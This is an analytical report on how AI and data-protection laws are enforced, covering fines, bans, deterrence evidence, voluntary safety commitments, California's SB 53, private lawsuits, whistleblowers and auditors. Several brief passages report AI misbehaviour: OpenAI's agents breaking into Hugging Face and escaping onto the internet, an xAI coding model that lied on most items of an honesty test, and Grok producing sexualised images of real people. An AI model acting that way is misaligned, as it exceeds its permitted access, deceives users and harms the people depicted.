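Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned AI systems that build facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping, which closely describes Clearview's method. The maximum fine is higher than under the GDPR but no easier to collect. Fines would be easier to collect from most large AI developers than from Clearview, because those developers have European subsidiaries and paying customers.

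### Italy's fast ban and slow fine

On 20 March 2023 a fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italian users' data, citing the breach, the lack of age checks and doubts about OpenAI's legal basis for using personal data. OpenAI suspended ChatGPT in Italy and restored it after committing to changes.

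The fine took much longer. The authority began formal proceedings in January 2024, and that November it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. OpenAI appealed. In March 2025 a court in Rome suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a bank guarantee for the full amount, which it did. On 18 March 2026 the court annulled both the fine and the campaign order.

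The court decided the case on jurisdiction. When ChatGPT launched, OpenAI had no establishment in the EU, so every national authority could act against it. On 15 February 2024, Ireland recognised OpenAI's new Irish subsidiary as its European base and became its lead authority. The court held that the unfinished Italian case should have moved to Dublin at that point. Italy argued that it could still punish violations that had already ended. The judge rejected this because, under that rule, a court would have to examine the violations before it could tell which authority could investigate them.

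Italy could have avoided this problem by reaching a final decision within 11 months of the breach. Because it took longer, it lost the case as well as the use of the money. The ruling also gives companies under investigation a way to change their regulator. OpenAI registered its Irish subsidiary four days after the breach, but the court made no finding about why, and a company expanding in Europe would have had other reasons to open one.

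The ruling did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. The authority could have asked Italy's highest court to review the ruling, but it is unclear whether it did. Other national authorities had already sent their OpenAI files to Ireland. A Norwegian complaint from March 2025, made after ChatGPT falsely told a man that he had murdered two of his children, also went to Ireland. It was still pending in August 2026.

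Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) summarizes Europe's enforcement record on generative AI as "one fine, zero survivors". This count omits Italy's €5 million fine in 2025 on Luka, the maker of the companion chatbot Replika. The AI Act avoids the problem Italy faced for general-purpose models, because the AI Office supervises their providers wherever they are headquartered.

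### Sanctions that do not depend on collecting money

The temporary ban affected ChatGPT within days, while the fine never brought in any money. Regulators have several other ways to change or stop a product. Ireland gave Google six months to make its data processing comply with the law and attached a similar order to an €11 million fine on Tinder's operator in November 2026, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Irish Data Protection Commission fines MTCH EUR 11 million*.

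A regulator can also delay a product before launch. In 2024, after complaints from noyb, the Irish authority paused Meta's plans to train AI on Europeans' personal data. Meta announced in May 2025 that it would go ahead, although authorities had not settled whether the training was lawful. The pause protected users for about a year but put little pressure on the authorities to decide.

In the United States, the FTC has ordered companies to delete models built with improperly obtained data. Its 2021 settlement with Everalbum, a photo storage company, required Everalbum to delete facial recognition models trained on users' pictures. Deletion takes away the benefit of the violation, which a fine may not do. It also destroys any lawful work that went into the model, so the penalty can be far out of proportion to the violation if only a small part of the training data was unlawful.

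Removing just that part is difficult. When noyb complained in 2024 that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure, OpenAI said it could block the information in response to certain prompts but couldn't correct it. Deletion is even harder once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, because copies remain on other people's computers.

The risk of a mistake also makes agencies cautious. If a court overturns a fine, the government can repay it, but it can't restore the customers a company loses through a wrongful withdrawal. Agencies therefore want strong evidence before ordering a withdrawal, although an early order has to come before the investigation is complete. Withdrawing a popular model would also disrupt the work of people and businesses that had done nothing wrong. Italy banned ChatGPT four months after its release, and a similar ban would be much harder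 to defend politically once schools and hospitals relied on the chatbot.

Under the GDPR, an authority that isn't a company's lead regulator can take urgent measures in its own country for up to three months. Longer restrictions need support at European level.

Companies without European assets can ignore product orders as easily as fines, but the platforms that distribute their products usually can't. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that when the EU's ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images took effect on 2 December 2026, the Commission was already questioning Google, Apple and Meta about how such apps reached users through their platforms. If these companies remove an app from their stores and stop advertising it, its developer loses most of its access to European users, even if no authority can identify the developer.

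## How AI companies respond to signs of enforcement

A fine that an agency collects late, or never, can still change what other companies do if they conclude that they could be next. They can infer this from an agency's hiring, guidance, requests for information, first cases and first fines, and from what politicians say they want enforced. Hiring investigators or suing a company should be stronger evidence than a speech, because the agency has spent money it can't get back, whereas a politician can reverse a statement the following week.

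It is much harder to show that a developer acted on any of these signals. The best measurement of how companies respond to signs of enforcement comes from American workplace safety.

### One press release and 210 inspections

In May 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, set a common publicity rule for its regional offices. If an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000 ($45,000 in some regions), the office would normally send local newspapers and trade publications a press release describing the violations. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this cutoff as a natural experiment. A workplace with $41,000 in penalties was probably no more dangerous than one with $39,000, but it was much more likely to appear in the newspaper. OSHA told only its own staff about the cutoff, so employers had no reason to aim just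 below it.

Johnson then looked at nearby workplaces in the same industry. Within five kilometres of a publicised workplace, later inspections found 73% fewer violations than near workplaces that had just missed the cutoff. The effect shrank with distance but was still detectable up to 50 kilometres away. Serious accidents also fell. Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. Johnson's 2017 draft conservatively estimated 40 or more, so the exact number is less certain than the direction of the effect.

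A former head of OSHA said that, according to company lawyers, their clients worried more about being named in a press release than about being fined, Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy reports. One reason is that other people can act on the news. A week after OSHA publicised violations at a flavourings manufacturer, Starbucks stopped doing business with the company. Workers seem to have mattered most. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) reports that press releases led employers to improve only in areas with strong unions.

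This is better evidence of general deterrence than any available about AI, but the multiple of 210 probably doesn't apply to AI companies. A press release about a poultry plant told its neighbours something new, whereas OpenAI and Google are in the news every day, so one more critical story adds less. Few AI developers have unions, but their researchers have some of the same leverage because they can easily move to a competitor.

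OSHA's publicity also depended on its inspections, because each press release reported specific violations that an inspector had found and set penalties for. By early December 2026, the AI Office had announced no such findings.

### Who signed the EU's code of practice

The European Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose AI on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the AI Act's duties for these models began and a year before it could fine anyone. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the code. Companies also expected signatories to face less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. The prospect of fines could therefore influence a company's decision to sign long before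 the Commission could impose them.

On 18 July, Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created "a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and went far beyond the Act (Euronews, 2025). Elon Musk's xAI announced on 31 July that it would sign only the safety and security chapter (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025). The next day, the Commission named the first 26 signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral (Kroet, 2025).

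No large developer joined or left the list of signatories over the following year, even as fines approached. An early version of the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* names 28 full signatories, and a later version names 21. Eight small companies had left, without any published reason, and one company had joined. On 30 July 2026, three days before the Commission gained its power to fine, Soares reported that Meta had still not signed and that Musk's company still accepted only one chapter.

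The approach of fines may still have had an effect, because the Act applies to a company whether or not it signs a code. Meta expanded its safety framework in 2026, adding 57 commitments by the count in *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026). It also signed a different EU code, on marking AI-generated content, five days before fines became possible, according to PPC Land. That code requires providers to add digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark to images, audio and video. More than 180 organisations had signed it by the end of July (Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026)). Meta apparently weighed the advantages and disadvantages of each code rather than refusing to cooperate with the EU altogether.

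Mistral, by contrast, signed every chapter of the 2025 code but came last of nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose reviewers urged it to publish a full safety framework. Mistral may still be complying, because the code asks signatories to send their framework to the AI Office, not to publish it, and the safety chapter covers only the most advanced models. Even so, signing the code is a weak guide to what a company does.

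The AI Office's letters to more than 30 companies in August 2026 suggest that many providers also neglected the duty to publish a summary of their training data during the year without fines. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) offers an explanation. A developer that describes its training data may be giving evidence to people who want to sue it under copyright or privacy law. If the penalties under those laws are larger than the penalty for staying silent, it is rational to break the disclosure rule. On this account, the companies were responding to the threat of enforcement by courts and other regulators.

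### Promises that carry no penalty

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models for dangerous abilities before release and protecting model weights from theft. No agency checked whether the companies kept them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched each company's public documents up to the end of 2024 for evidence.

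The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which joined a year after the others, scored lowest, at 13%. Companies did best on promises that also helped them sell products. For example, all 16 reported what their models can do, which is similar to advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had a documented arrangement for sharing information with the government, and no company could show that it supported efforts to teach the public about AI. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, and the average score was 17%.

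These scores measure what companies disclosed, so a company with excellent security and no public description of it would also score zero. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some secrecy about security is reasonable. Two researchers scored every item separately and disagreed on about a quarter of them, partly because the commitments don't make clear what counts as "empowering" a safety team. The study also has no scores from before 2023 and none for companies that made no promises, so it can't show whether the commitments changed anyone's behaviour. It does show that many companies signed without publicly documenting what they did next.

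xAI gives a sharper example because its promise contained a number. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, it and other developers had promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks. Its full version came out in August 2025, six months after its own deadline. It ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty called MASK. A week later, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time. The company argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, the advocacy group that has accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, but the disputed limit and the test score both come from xAI. Three months later, the Future of Life Institute (2025) still listed xAI's framework as "substantially implemented".

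### Before and after SB 53

From 1 January 2026, California's law required large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a summary of risk assessments. Both practices had been voluntary.

Publishing a framework was already common by December 2025. Twelve of the 20 companies that had promised one had published it by then, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that the state laws that passed were the ones that copied what the industry already did. A high rate of publication in 2026 is therefore very weak evidence about the effect of California's penalties.

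The quality of the frameworks is more informative. The Future of Life Institute asks a panel of experts to grade companies twice a year. The table compares its *AI Safety Index* (2025), from before the law took effect, with the July 2026 edition, from after, for the five American developers in both. The overall score runs from 0 to 4.3.

| Developer | Framework grade, December 2025 | Framework grade, July 2026 | Overall score, December 2025 | Overall score, July 2026 |
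|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | C- | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| xAI | D+ | D | 1.17 | 0.65 |

Two framework grades rose, two fell and one stayed the same. If the law had pushed developers to write better frameworks, most grades should have risen, though small changes mean little because the grades are averages of a few experts' opinions. The reviewers noted that all five companies had published fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached, but complained that the documents sometimes lacked measurable thresholds and independent audits. They also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development on their own if a model became too dangerous.

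Zhu compared successive versions of seven developers' frameworks, commitment by commitment, and checked whether each developer's own announcement or list of changes disclosed what had changed. Of 392 significant changes that came with some kind of announcement, 64% were not fully identified in it, and 30% were not mentioned at all. When developers altered an existing commitment, they weakened, removed or relocated it three times out of four. Google DeepMind, for example, had defined one threshold as speeding up AI research to a rate such as twice that of 2020–2024. The new version referred only to "historical rates", while the announcement said the company had "sharpened" its definitions.

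The law's start date made no visible difference. In the three revisions developers completed before the law took effect, 60% of the changes were not fully identified, compared with 67% in the five completed afterward. Eight revisions are too few to detect a modest effect. Zhu also relied on AI models to do much of the coding and to check it, with no second human reader. Perhaps more importantly, SB 53 doesn't require a list of changes. A developer can meet its duty to justify a material change with a few general paragraphs.

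xAI may not have done even that. Zhu counted 44 significant changes in its framework between December 2025 and June 2026 and found no published account of them. If xAI gave no justification anywhere else, it probably missed a requirement that an official could check in an afternoon. No public enforcement action appears to have followed.

Anthropic's response to SB 53 shows how a developer can limit which of its promises a law holds it to. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a new Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Anthropic explained that the older policy describes best practice, which can go beyond legal requirements. In Gallagher's view, the company moved its legal exposure to a thinner document with no binding safeguards. Both descriptions could be accurate. Either way, Anthropic said it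 wrote the new framework to comply with SB 53, which is unusually direct evidence that a developer responded to a law.

In the same announcement, Anthropic said the law ensured that companies could not quietly abandon their commitments. In February 2026 it dropped its voluntary policy's promise to pause development if it couldn't meet its own safety thresholds. It explained that decision openly and at length, but Zhu found that it did not mention 27 of the 86 significant changes in the same revision.

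Zhu's figures give little support for the idea that enforceable laws made companies retreat from their promises. Of the commitments that developers altered, they weakened 78% in the revisions before the law and 72% in those after it. Anthropic's staff gave a different reason for dropping the pause, which was that competitors were not bound by anything similar.

Companies have also published safety reports late. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before publishing its safety documentation, and in July xAI released Grok 4 about six weeks before publishing its own. After the law took effect, the disputed delays were shorter. On 12 February 2026 Google released an improved version of its Deep Think reasoning mode and said that its existing evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro covered it. A week later it published documentation for a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to Gallagher,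 the improved Deep Think had apparently been running on that model all along. The law may be the reason the delays were shorter. But watchdogs picked these cases because they looked bad, and the allegation that OpenAI published no risk assessments for its Astra models in September 2026 is evidence against an improvement.

### Grok and the undressed photos

In late December 2025 users of X, Musk's social network, found that xAI's chatbot Grok would edit photos of real women, and sometimes children, to show them in bikinis or underwear. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. Because the harm was public and authorities in several countries reacted within the same fortnight, the episode is a rare chance to see how a developer responds to pressure from many regulators at once.

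| Date in January 2026 | Who acted | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | India's IT ministry | Gave X 72 hours to remove unlawful images and report back |
| 5 | Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator | Demanded an explanation by 9 January |
| 8 | European Commission | Ordered X to preserve its documents about Grok |
| 9 | X | Limited Grok's image generation on X to paying subscribers |
| 10–11 | Indonesia and Malaysia | Blocked Grok |
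| 12 | Ofcom | Opened a formal investigation |
| 14 | California's attorney general | Announced an investigation |
| 14 | X | Said it had stopped Grok on X from editing photos of real people into revealing clothing |
| 16 | California's attorney general | Sent xAI a letter demanding that it stop |
| 26 | European Commission | Opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act |

X made its first change seven days after India's demand, but anyone who paid could still use the feature. It announced a real restriction five days later. Nobody had fined the company over the images by then, and the Commission opened its formal case 12 days after the restriction. The authorities that acted before the restriction used quick measures, such as blocking a service or opening an investigation.

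The Commission had already fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act on 5 December 2025, about three weeks before the images began to spread. The fine concerned misleading verification badges, advertising records and data for researchers, so it gave the company little reason to expect trouble over an image tool. A fine may deter other companies from the same violation without making the fined company more careful in other areas.

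Pressure came from politicians and the press as well as regulators. British ministers talked about banning X, American senators asked Apple and Google to remove the apps from their stores, and the images were front-page news for two weeks. The timing alone isn't enough to tell which of these mattered.

Besides the restriction on editing, X said on 14 January that it would block users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear in places where such images are illegal. Public anger was not confined to those places, so X would have had no reason to limit the block to them if it had been responding only to its reputation.

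The announcement also did not fully solve the problem. Reporters who tested Grok in the following weeks could still get it to produce sexualised images of real people, particularly through the separate Grok app, so a regulator that had relied on the announcement would have closed its case too early. Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, after the company had promised further safeguards.

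### Why OpenAI asked for a stricter law

On 21 August 2026, about a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to cover models still in training or testing, and to require developers to monitor those models for serious incidents and strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that OpenAI had opposed California's stricter bill in 2024 and did not support SB 53 until the governor had signed it.

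There are good reasons to see the request as strategic. California's legislative session was in its last days, so an immediate change was unlikely and OpenAI risked little by asking. OpenAI also proposed a narrow definition of a serious incident, under which a model would have to be capable of getting past another organisation's security and compromising its confidential information. An agent that escaped onto the internet without threatening anyone's data might not count. OpenAI also favours what it calls "reverse federalism", in which states pass compatible laws that later become a national standard. One predictable set of rules would be cheaper for it than many different ones. The journalist Pranav Dixit made the more cynical point that the company could advertise how powerful its unreleased models were while taking credit for caution.

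The main evidence for OpenAI's sincerity is that it paused one kind of training on its upcoming models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, both of which put it at a disadvantage when competitors carry on. The proposed rule would also have covered OpenAI's own embarrassing incident. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had criticised OpenAI's conduct over SB 53, welcomed the specific proposal because many policymakers still don't realise that a model can be dangerous before its release.

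The two readings are compatible. A developer that wants to be careful loses customers if its competitors are not, so it has both a selfish and a responsible reason to want a law that binds everyone. A Google DeepMind employee quoted by The Next Web doubted that xAI would ever slow down voluntarily. According to Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, a company that has promised to slow down when a model becomes dangerous is under "an enormous amount of pressure" to decide that the model isn't dangerous.

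A better test of sincerity is whether a company follows its own recommendations before anyone requires it to. OpenAI did not say whether it would monitor models in training if the amendments failed. California's later complaint that OpenAI withheld details from investigators weakens the case that the company was sincere. But a company facing a lawsuit has legal reasons to hold back documents even if it sincerely wants a better law.

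### Separating regulators from everyone else

Most changes in how AI companies behave have several possible causes. Customers want to know that a model is secure, researchers threaten to leave, and newspapers publish embarrassing stories, often in the same weeks that a regulator sends questions. In the summer of 2026, for example, 1,134 people working in AI asked the US government for a way to slow the race between companies. If a developer strengthens its safeguards after several such pressures, an outsider can't conclude that the AI Office caused the change just because its letter arrived first.

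Johnson could isolate the effect of publicity because OSHA treated similar workplaces differently for an arbitrary reason. AI regulators supervise too few developers for a similar comparison, and they choose their targets because something seems wrong. The closest substitutes are changes that match a law's terms so exactly that nothing else explains them well, such as X's blocks in countries where the images were illegal and Anthropic's separate document for SB 53. Both suggest that developers read legal texts carefully and change only what those texts require.

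Neither example shows that developers pay attention to an agency's staff or budget. The training-data summaries could provide some evidence, because they are public and dated. The more than 30 companies that the AI Office wrote to in August 2026 had gone a year without meeting the summary requirement. Most are too obscure to have faced much pressure from newspapers or customers. If many published their summaries in the weeks after 24 August, and few had done so in the three weeks between the start of fines and the letters, the letters would be the most likely explanation.

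## Lawsuits, whistleblowers and auditors in place of agencies

A letter or a press release can help a small agency's staff do more, but someone at the agency still has to notice a violation and decide to pursue it. Legislators can shift some of that work to others by letting victims sue, protecting or paying employees who report their employer, or requiring companies to hire outside auditors. American privacy law is a good test of private lawsuits, and pollution control in India is a better test of outside auditors.

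### Two states, two biometric privacy laws

Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act in 2008, and Texas passed a similar law in 2009. Both require a company to inform people and get their consent before collecting fingerprints, face scans or other biometric identifiers. Illinois lets the people affected sue, while in Texas only the attorney general can.

| | Illinois | Texas |
|---|---|---|
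| Amount per violation | $1,000 if negligent, $5,000 if reckless or intentional | Up to $25,000 |
| First case against a large technology company | 2015 | 2022 |
| Number of cases | Well over 1,000 by 2023 | Two publicly known by May 2025 |
| Facebook (now Meta) | $650 million, approved in 2021 | $1.4 billion over five years, agreed in 2024 |
| Google | $100 million, agreed in 2022 | $1.375 billion, agreed in 2025, including claims about location tracking and private browsing |

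Texas's law had the larger penalty, but the state brought no case for nearly 13 years. Illinois's law was also almost unused until 2015, so a right to sue doesn't guarantee quick enforcement. Lawyers first had to notice the law and find out whether the cases would be profitable. Filings rose sharply after 2019, when the Illinois Supreme Court ruled in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* that people could sue over a violation even if it had done them no further harm.

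The two Facebook cases concerned the same feature, which recognised faces in users' photos and suggested whom to tag. Illinois users sued in 2015. Facebook announced in November 2021 that it would shut the system down and delete more than a billion face templates, and Texas sued three months later. The settlements come to around $50 per resident in both states, but Texas got its money only after the practice had ended. The shutdown can't be attributed to the Illinois lawsuit alone, because the FTC had also restricted Facebook's use of face recognition in 2019.

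The products that companies withheld also suggest how seriously they took each law. Sony sold its robot dog Aibo, which recognises its owners' faces, in Texas but not in Illinois. In 2018, however, Google withheld from both states a feature that matched selfies with paintings, four years before Texas brought its first case. The Texas law therefore had some effect before it was enforced, at least where compliance meant giving up a novelty. Google kept grouping faces in its much more important photo service, a practice that cases in both states later challenged.

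The comparison is an imperfect natural experiment, because Illinois requires written consent and Texas doesn't, and because a different Texas attorney general might have sued much earlier. But the wording of the laws doesn't easily explain the 13-year gap.

Texas hired private law firms to work alongside its own staff on the Meta case, in return for a share of the proceeds. A state can therefore use private lawyers to expand its capacity while keeping control over whether to sue.

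### What Illinois paid for its lawsuits

Many of the Illinois cases were against employers such as restaurants and nursing homes, not technology companies. These employers had used time clocks that scanned workers' fingers without getting written consent. Some were small and had probably never heard of the law. An agency could have sent them a warning letter, but a lawyer working for a share of the settlement has a financial incentive to sue.

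The amounts could be extreme. In 2022 a jury found that the railway company BNSF had violated the law 45,600 times, resulting in an award of $228 million. The judge later set the amount aside, and BNSF settled for $75 million. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that every scan was a separate violation. White Castle, a hamburger chain with about 9,500 affected employees, estimated that this could cost it $17 billion. The court recognised the problem and suggested that legislators address it.

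Illinois amended its biometric privacy law in August 2024. A person can now recover only once when the same company repeatedly collects the same identifier in the same way. For White Castle's 9,500 employees, the maximum for collecting fingerprints would be $47.5 million, less than 0.3% of the company's estimate under the old rule. The amendment also confirmed that an electronic signature counts as written consent. People can still sue, so Illinois reduced the excessive penalties without moving enforcement to an agency.

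Private suits have also restricted Clearview AI's business, which European regulators have not managed to do with roughly €100 million in fines that remain unpaid. The American Civil Liberties Union and several groups representing vulnerable people sued the company under the Illinois law. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to stop offering its face database to most private companies anywhere in the United States. The suit could succeed because the plaintiffs had access to an American court with power over the company.

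### Which AI laws let people sue

Legislators have mostly allowed private suits where an AI system harms an identifiable person. California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, lets injured users claim their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Another California law, AB 621, lets people shown in sexual deepfakes sue anyone who knowingly helps distribute the deepfakes, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). In Illinois, workers can sue over discrimination by an employer's AI after complaining to a state agency.

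Laws on frontier models, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, usually leave penalties to the state attorney general. Texas did the same in its general AI law, which took effect in January 2026, despite its experience with biometric privacy.

The EU's AI Act gives individuals no right to damages, but consumer organisations can bring collective actions over breaches that harm consumers. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover software, apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. If a product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm that occurred, courts must presume that the product was defective. Once the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply, a person injured by such a system could cite a breach of them in a private suit.

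One reason to treat frontier models differently is that nobody outside a developer knows when it has skipped a step in its safety framework, and no one has a loss to claim until something goes wrong. A worker whose employer uses a fingerprint time clock, by contrast, knows that it scanned her finger and that she signed nothing.

Once it does, private lawyers can move quickly. By 30 September 2026 a non-profit and a law firm had filed a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. California's own suit followed about seven weeks later. The private plaintiffs relied on the state's computer-fraud law and argued that the agents' autonomy was no defence. A 2025 California law, AB 316, prevents developers and users of AI from blaming harm on a system's autonomy.

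### Employees who report their employer

An employee can learn of a skipped safety test months before anyone is harmed. SB 53 prohibits a frontier developer from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the attorney general, federal authorities or a manager. If the company retaliates, they can sue, and the company may have to pay their legal costs. Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal reporting channel.

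These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents, according to Latham & Watkins. A contractor may not qualify, nor may an engineer who builds the training system and happens to see a falsified test result. Late amendments narrowed the group, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

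California's older labour law protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to the government, so the engineer could rely on it to report a breach of SB 53. "Illusion" is therefore too strong a word. The gap in protection is widest for contractors, and for employees outside the safety team who see something dangerous but legal.

Even safety staff may be unsure whether SB 53 protects them. According to Duball, The New York Times reported in September that OpenAI had ignored employees' warnings about security months before the Hugging Face break-in. To be protected, an employee who took those warnings to the state would have needed reasonable grounds to connect poorly secured tests with a catastrophe on the scale that SB 53 requires, and the actual break-in fell far short of that scale.

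New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections of its own, but the state's general labour law covers current and former employees and many independent contractors, a wider group than California's AI law protects. It also protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. In September 2026 the attorney general invited AI workers to report anonymously through her office's online portal, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). She did not name any company or investigation in the invitation.

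The AI Office opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025. Since 2 August 2026 the EU's general whistleblower rules have protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, including contractors and former staff. Neither the EU nor the two states pay for such reports.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, pays whistleblowers. If a tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the whistleblower can receive between 10% and 30% of the money collected. By September 2024 the SEC had paid over $2.2 billion to 444 people, including one award of $279 million.

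Rewards seem to encourage people to report what they know. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees brought 41% of the frauds to light in health care, where people who expose fraud against the government can often claim a share of the money recovered, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

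The size of the penalty limits the whistleblower's reward. If California copied the SEC's percentages, an employee who exposed a single violation of SB 53 would get at most $300,000, which many researchers at leading AI companies earn in well under a year. Under the SEC's own rules, the employee would get nothing, because the penalty would not exceed $1 million. The European provider in the earlier example faces a maximum fine of €600 million, so the same percentages could produce a reward of between €60 million and €180 million, which might persuade someone to risk their career.

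Export controls also look suitable for whistleblower rewards, since the penalties are large and brokers' employees know where the chips went. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025, would reward people who report smuggling with 10% to 30% of the resulting fines.

Whistleblower programs still need agency staff to read the tips. The SEC received almost 25,000 in the year to September 2024, more than half of them from two people, and made awards to 47 individuals that year. An AI agency would get far fewer, but it would need technical staff to judge whether a complaint about a model's safety tests is serious, and these agencies lack such staff.

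No publicly known enforcement case under an AI law has begun with a whistleblower. The nearest example is a 2024 complaint to the SEC, in which OpenAI employees said the company's confidentiality agreements discouraged reports to regulators. The SEC does not appear to have taken any public action in response. Agencies keep their sources secret, so a tip may have prompted one of the current investigations. But companies' announcements and outside researchers revealed the incidents that led to the 2026 inquiries.

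### What happened when auditors stopped working for the polluter

An auditor examines a company without waiting for a complaint. But the company usually chooses and pays the auditor, who may lose a client by reporting a problem.

The Indian state of Gujarat used third-party auditors to check industrial pollution. They reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, tiny particles that damage the lungs. The true figure was 59%, according to Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The auditors had therefore correctly reported fewer than one in eight of the plants over the limit. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that auditors were inventing passing results instead of measuring badly.

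The researchers ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants with the state's environmental regulator. For a randomly chosen half, they changed three things at once. They randomly assigned each plant an auditor, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent other technicians to repeat a sample of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit. The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest average improvement that came mostly from the worst polluters. Audit firms that worked under both systems during the same period reported more honestly under the new one, so the old system's problem was mainly its incentives, not a shortage of honest or competent auditors.

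Duflo and colleagues changed several things together, so the experiment can't show whether random assignment, central payment or rechecking mattered most. It also doesn't show that honest audits work without a regulator, because the reports went to a state agency that could close a plant or cut off its water and power. Plants had little reason to clean up unless they thought the agency might use those powers.

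Richer countries have had to supervise auditors too. After the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. In 2023 its inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence to support their opinion in 46% of the audits they reviewed. The board deliberately picks riskier audits, so the average audit is probably better. Still, these auditors had detailed standards developed over decades, and AI auditors have almost none.

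### The auditors promised to the White House

On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). According to Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the two-page accord asks developers of frontier models to have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports. In early December the companies, with SpaceX listed in place of its subsidiary xAI, agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing any work.

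The accord creates no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", and the White House announced no way to enforce it. A company that falsely told the public it had an independent auditor might still be violating federal or state laws against deceiving consumers. It would be much harder to pursue a company that missed the deadline and admitted it.

| | Gujarat experiment | White House accord |
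|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Researchers, at random | The company |
| Who pays | A central pool, at a fixed rate | Not specified |
| Who rechecks the work | Independent technicians | Nobody |
| Who receives the findings | The state regulator | A committee of the company's board |

The accord also doesn't define independence, specify who is qualified to audit, or address conflicts of interest. Desai (2026) warns in *Schellman CEO* that these omissions could let a company hire the firm that designed its controls or keep major risks out of the audit. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would benefit from a rule that only accredited auditors qualify, but the accord does leave these points out.

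Before the companies signed, more than 100 researchers and others had proposed stricter conditions in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Evaluators would have no other significant business with the company and accept no payment that depends on their findings. They would also have the same access as senior staff, the right to publish, and funding that continues even after an unfavourable report. The funding condition is meant to solve the same problem that central payment solved in Gujarat.

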